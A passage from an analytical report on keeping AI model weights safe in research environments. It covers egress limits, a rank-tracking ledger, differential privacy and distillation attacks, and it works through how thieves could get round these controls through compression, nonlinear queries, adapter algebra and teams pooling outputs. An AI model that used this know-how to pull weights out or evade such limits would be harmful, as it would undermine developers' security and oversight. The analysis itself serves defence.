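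Compression gives much more direct help to an intruder who has already reached the weight files. Brown and colleagues model a theft from a server that sends users only text. In their example, the stolen model has 1.8 trillion weights, and the thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data those accounts receive. They calculate that the theft would take 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected rises from 0.2% to 83%. These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, but 32-fold compression would shorten the theft by the same factor under any limit on the rate of outgoing data. Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to be harder to compress, but this increased its compressed size by only 3% to 10%.

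### A ledger of released directions

An environment could keep a more exact account for each matrix. The design here is derived from Chin and Ozsoyoglu's audit of sum queries. It is untested, and nobody appears to have built such an account for model weights.

Their audit stores each answered query as a row showing whose values the sum includes. For a weight matrix, the input vector replaces that row, because each output is a sum of weights multiplied by the entries of the input. The ledger records the span of all inputs whose outputs have been released, which is every vector that scaling and adding those inputs can produce. If a new input lies inside the span, analysts could already calculate its output, so releasing it reveals nothing more about the matrix. If the input lies outside the span, releasing its output raises the rank of the recorded inputs by one.

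Suppose a matrix takes four inputs and the environment limits the rank to three:

| Project | Input | Rank if the output leaves | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | release |
| A | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | release |
| B | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | release |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 3 | release |
| D | (1, 0, 1, 2) | 4 | refuse |

Project B's input is twice Project A's first input plus A's second, so its output is the same combination of A's outputs. Project D would release only one vector, but that vector and the earlier releases would together determine the whole matrix. A checker who looked at D's request alone would have no reason to refuse it.

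The ledger has to cover every project, and it should record an input as soon as the output leaves, even if the input stays inside. Otherwise, one team could take out the inputs to a matrix for a well-known set of test questions, and another could take out the outputs for the same questions. Anyone with both files could then solve for the matrix, which neither team could do with its own file alone.

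The ledger can record an average over several tokens as a single input. Gradients need a second record, for the directions of the error signals. If the matrix has d inputs and m outputs, the released inputs have rank r, and the error signals have rank s, the number of weights still free to vary is:

(d − r) × (m − s)

This is the quarter of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that remained unknown after an analyst had activations and gradients for 2,048 tokens.

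Rounding can hide weak directions, so the formula for standard errors in a regression gives a better measure than a simple count of directions. Suppose each released output has a random error of 0.01, and 100 tokens each have a component of size 1 in some direction. Least squares would then recover the weights in that direction with an error of about 0.01/√100, or 0.001. If a typical weight is 0.02, that is accurate enough to be useful to a thief. The ledger could block a release that would bring the expected error below a chosen minimum.

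The main drawback is that the allowance runs out quickly. At a width of 4,096, one project that saved a matrix's inputs and outputs for 3,000 words of text could use all of it. Later teams could then receive only outputs that earlier releases already determine, for as long as the developer kept the model secret. Chin and Ozsoyoglu's audit has the same problem, but researchers using a table of 1,000 people don't usually want millions of vectors.

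The ledger's refusals could also reveal a little information, unlike refusals in the audit for sums. The inputs to a matrix deep inside a model depend on the secret weights before it, so an analyst who learns that an input falls outside the span learns something about those weights.

### Where the ledger fails

The ledger relies on a property of linear maps, that the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their outputs. Nonlinear blocks don't have this property. Take the small block from the attacks on ReLU networks:

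output = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The block's output is 7 for the input (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). Every pair of numbers is a linear combination of these two inputs, so the ledger would treat all further outputs as redundant. A linear map would give 8 for (1, 1), but the block gives 5, which is new information. An analyst could send any number of chosen inputs without adding to the recorded rank. Hasan and Vassilev's attack used 8,193 queries on a block with 64 inputs, and the ledger would count at most 64 of them.

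In principle, the environment could build a much larger table of how fast each released number changes as each weight changes, and use the rank of that table. For 8 billion weights and as many released numbers, the table would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Its rank would also show only whether small changes to the weights would affect the outputs, not whether anyone could find the weights.

If each team has its own allowance, teams can collude by combining their outputs. A shared ledger solves this inside one environment, but teams could still combine outputs from different services that host the same model. Fine-tuned versions need to share the ledger too, because an analyst who has an adapter can calculate its contribution to an output and subtract it, which leaves the output of the original matrix.

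Knowledge of a related open model can make the ledger badly wrong. Suppose a developer builds a secret model by adding a rank-one adapter to a public one, and the difference between the two versions of a small matrix is:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 2 | 4 |
| Second output | 3 | 6 |

One released output can reveal the first column, and one error signal can reveal the first row. The rows of a rank-one matrix are multiples of each other, so the remaining number must be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, even though the ledger's formula treats it as undetermined. In exact arithmetic, the same algebra can generally recover a rank-16 difference in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from sixteen activations and sixteen error signals, although the formula would treat 99.2% of the weights as undetermined. The limit from counting bits also shrinks, because the attacker needs only the information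 that the public model lacks.

### Controls borrowed from output checking

Cell thresholds give model weights almost no protection, because every activation already combines thousands of weights, and requiring an average over ten tokens only means the analyst has to use more text.

The rules for implicit samples are more useful. Two slightly different inputs to a nonlinear block are the equivalent of two samples that differ by a few people. Software could compare each new job's inputs with earlier ones and flag close pairs, but it would also flag ordinary steering experiments, and an attacker could avoid detection by using inputs that are further apart.

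Volume caps carry over well if they apply to each matrix as well as to the whole model. US disclosure officers can approve one estimate for every 30 people in a sample. One released number for every 30 weights would allow about 267 million numbers from an 8-billion-weight model, or 21 of the activation files. That is 533 megabytes, less than half the size of the model at 1.15 bits per weight, but an analyst needs only an eighth as many numbers to solve for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The same ratio applied to that matrix alone would allow 559,000 numbers, enough for the inputs and outputs of only 68 tokens.

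Releasing summaries can reduce the volume of output far more than a cap that still allowed the research to continue. Salehmohamed and colleagues collected their activations to train classifiers that detect when the model is making up an answer. A team studying a secret model could train such classifiers inside the environment and leave with accuracy scores and perhaps the classifiers themselves. A linear classifier for one layer has 4,096 weights and takes up 8 kilobytes. Releasing only summaries wouldn't suit a team that wants to publish the activations for others to use, as Salehmohamed and colleagues did.

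Some summaries are also large. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for a layer of width 4,096 has about 134 million weights, eight times as many as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from the model. It is trained on the model's activations, but how much it reveals about the model's weights is unknown.

Adding independent noise has the same weakness as it does for confidential records, because an analyst can average it out by using more tokens.

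### Differential privacy and a single secret

Differential privacy can hide one patient's data because a useful count barely depends on any one record. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model's weights, which are a single secret that every output depends on.

To apply the definition, the people running an environment would have to decide what counts as one record. If the record is the complete set of weights, an ε of 0.1 means that no result can be more than about 10.5% more likely with the real model than with any other weights, including random ones. An evaluator could learn almost nothing from a test of dangerous capabilities under that guarantee.

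If each weight is treated as a separate record, the noise could be smaller, but a thief wants millions of weights together. With an ε of 0.1 for each weight, the limit on ε for a matrix of 16.8 million weights is about 1.7 million, which provides no protection.

Noise can still limit how much information leaves. Under a result from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a number with independent Gaussian noise conveys at most this many bits, where S is the variance of the signal and N is the variance of the noise:

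½ log₂(1 + S/N)

If the noise has a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, S/N is 100 and the limit is about 3.3 bits per number. It would then take the activations of at least about 3,000 responses to carry as many bits as the 8-billion-weight model, compared with 640 responses at 16 bits per number. An environment could add up these limits across projects, much as it would add up privacy losses, and the total would hold against any method of attack. But the total would apply to the model as a whole, so an attacker could use all of it to learn about one layer.

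### Copying behaviour without the weights

Someone who wants a functional copy can avoid these obstacles by training another model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. According to *The Behavioral Leak*, by dianawolftorres, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had carried out more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in patterns that suggested distillation. Anthropic reported no theft of weights. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a per-account limit would have had to be very strict to stop the collection.

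A copy may need little data. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's own report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to improve a model's performance on tests of coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript has 2,000 tokens at about 17 bits each, 10,000 of them take up 42 megabytes, less than two of the activation files. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of that size, using a language model and adapters for different topics.

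An egress limit based on the size of the weights therefore offers no real protection against distillation. But Brown and colleagues note that copies trained on a model's answers usually perform much worse than the original. Distillation also requires the attacker to have or train another capable model.

Anthropic tries to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. According to ai.rud.is, it gives users summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and a smaller model shortens some of Claude's explanations between tool calls. Anthropic tested these defences by training models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and the company says the defences are "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. A research environment that released full reasoning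 or logits would give a distiller some of the information that these defences remove.

The risk goes beyond lost sales. Anthropic argues in *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, argues that distillation lets Chinese developers lock in gains from each new generation of American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, but it has continued to find distillation. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists distillation among seven kinds of misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

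Even yes/no answers can pass on some of a model's ability. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on problems that a stronger model, Claude Opus, could solve and a weaker one, Claude Haiku, had got wrong. Haiku generated ten yes/no questions about each problem, and Opus answered them. With those answers, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of the problems on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

These results overstate what Opus contributed. On grade-school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 23% of its mistakes with Opus's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. Opus also had the correct solution when it replied. Each ten-bit exchange helps with only one problem, so the method doesn't produce a lasting copy. Rinberg and colleagues use the method to argue for stricter egress limits on stronger models. The strongest would send only yes/no answers, and a weaker model would write the full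 response. That might work for a chatbot, but it would be of little use to a researcher who needs activations.

### What laboratories and research services limit

Anthropic already restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, which introduced these limits in May 2025 and called them preliminary, explains that the weights' large size helps defenders because copying them requires an unusual amount of traffic. Anthropic hopes to make the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. It did not say what the current limits are.

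In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed these egress limits alongside other controls, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights. It said the programme was not designed to stop the most capable state attackers, or insiders with regular access to systems that process the weights. The August report listed egress limits again, according to ai.rud.is, but Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version.

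Rate limits on output are less useful against the slow accumulation of approved results. A limit that stretched the copying of a 2-terabyte model over a year would still allow about 5.5 gigabytes a day, or more than 200 of the activation files. A thief who could compress the weights to 1.15 bits each would need only 26 days. An environment for outside researchers would need to limit the total output as well as the rate.

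In a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five levels of security for model weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the report identifies 38 kinds of attack. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings for the highest level, with strictly separated systems and devices that let data flow in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, because their limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for general use. Those restrictions would also hinder researchers who want to run new code.

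Egress limits can't protect every secret in such a building. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a few lines of code or a short conversation can convey some of a developer's technical ideas. The width of a model's layers, which logits can reveal, takes even less data to convey.

The clearest proposal for outside researchers comes from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the service that runs experiments on open-weight models. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes protecting secret models with contracts that forbid weight extraction and limits on outgoing data. Researchers would do most of their work inside the service and download very little. Bau expects that stealing the weights would then take the combined bandwidth of all the users for many months, making the theft easy to notice.

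That expectation assumes that the thief has to move the full weights. Compressing them 14-fold would cut ten months to about three weeks. The expectation also hardly applies to a single layer, which is a tiny share of the total. NDIF would need to restrict jobs as well as downloads, because its present service lets users reach the model's parameters directly (Fiotto-Kaufman et al.).

Tools that look for data hidden in a model's answers would not fill this gap, because they do not cover weights that a model reveals through its intended outputs. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

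Anthropic has also begun testing stricter conditions for its own staff. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan for a "mock secure research environment" to learn how isolated networks and limited remote connections would affect productivity. By October 2026 it had built prototype environments and run work in them, though it had paid less attention to physical security. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but in October it said it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future.

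Anthropic (2026) says it has committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support such access, including what evaluators need to see and how to protect their independence.
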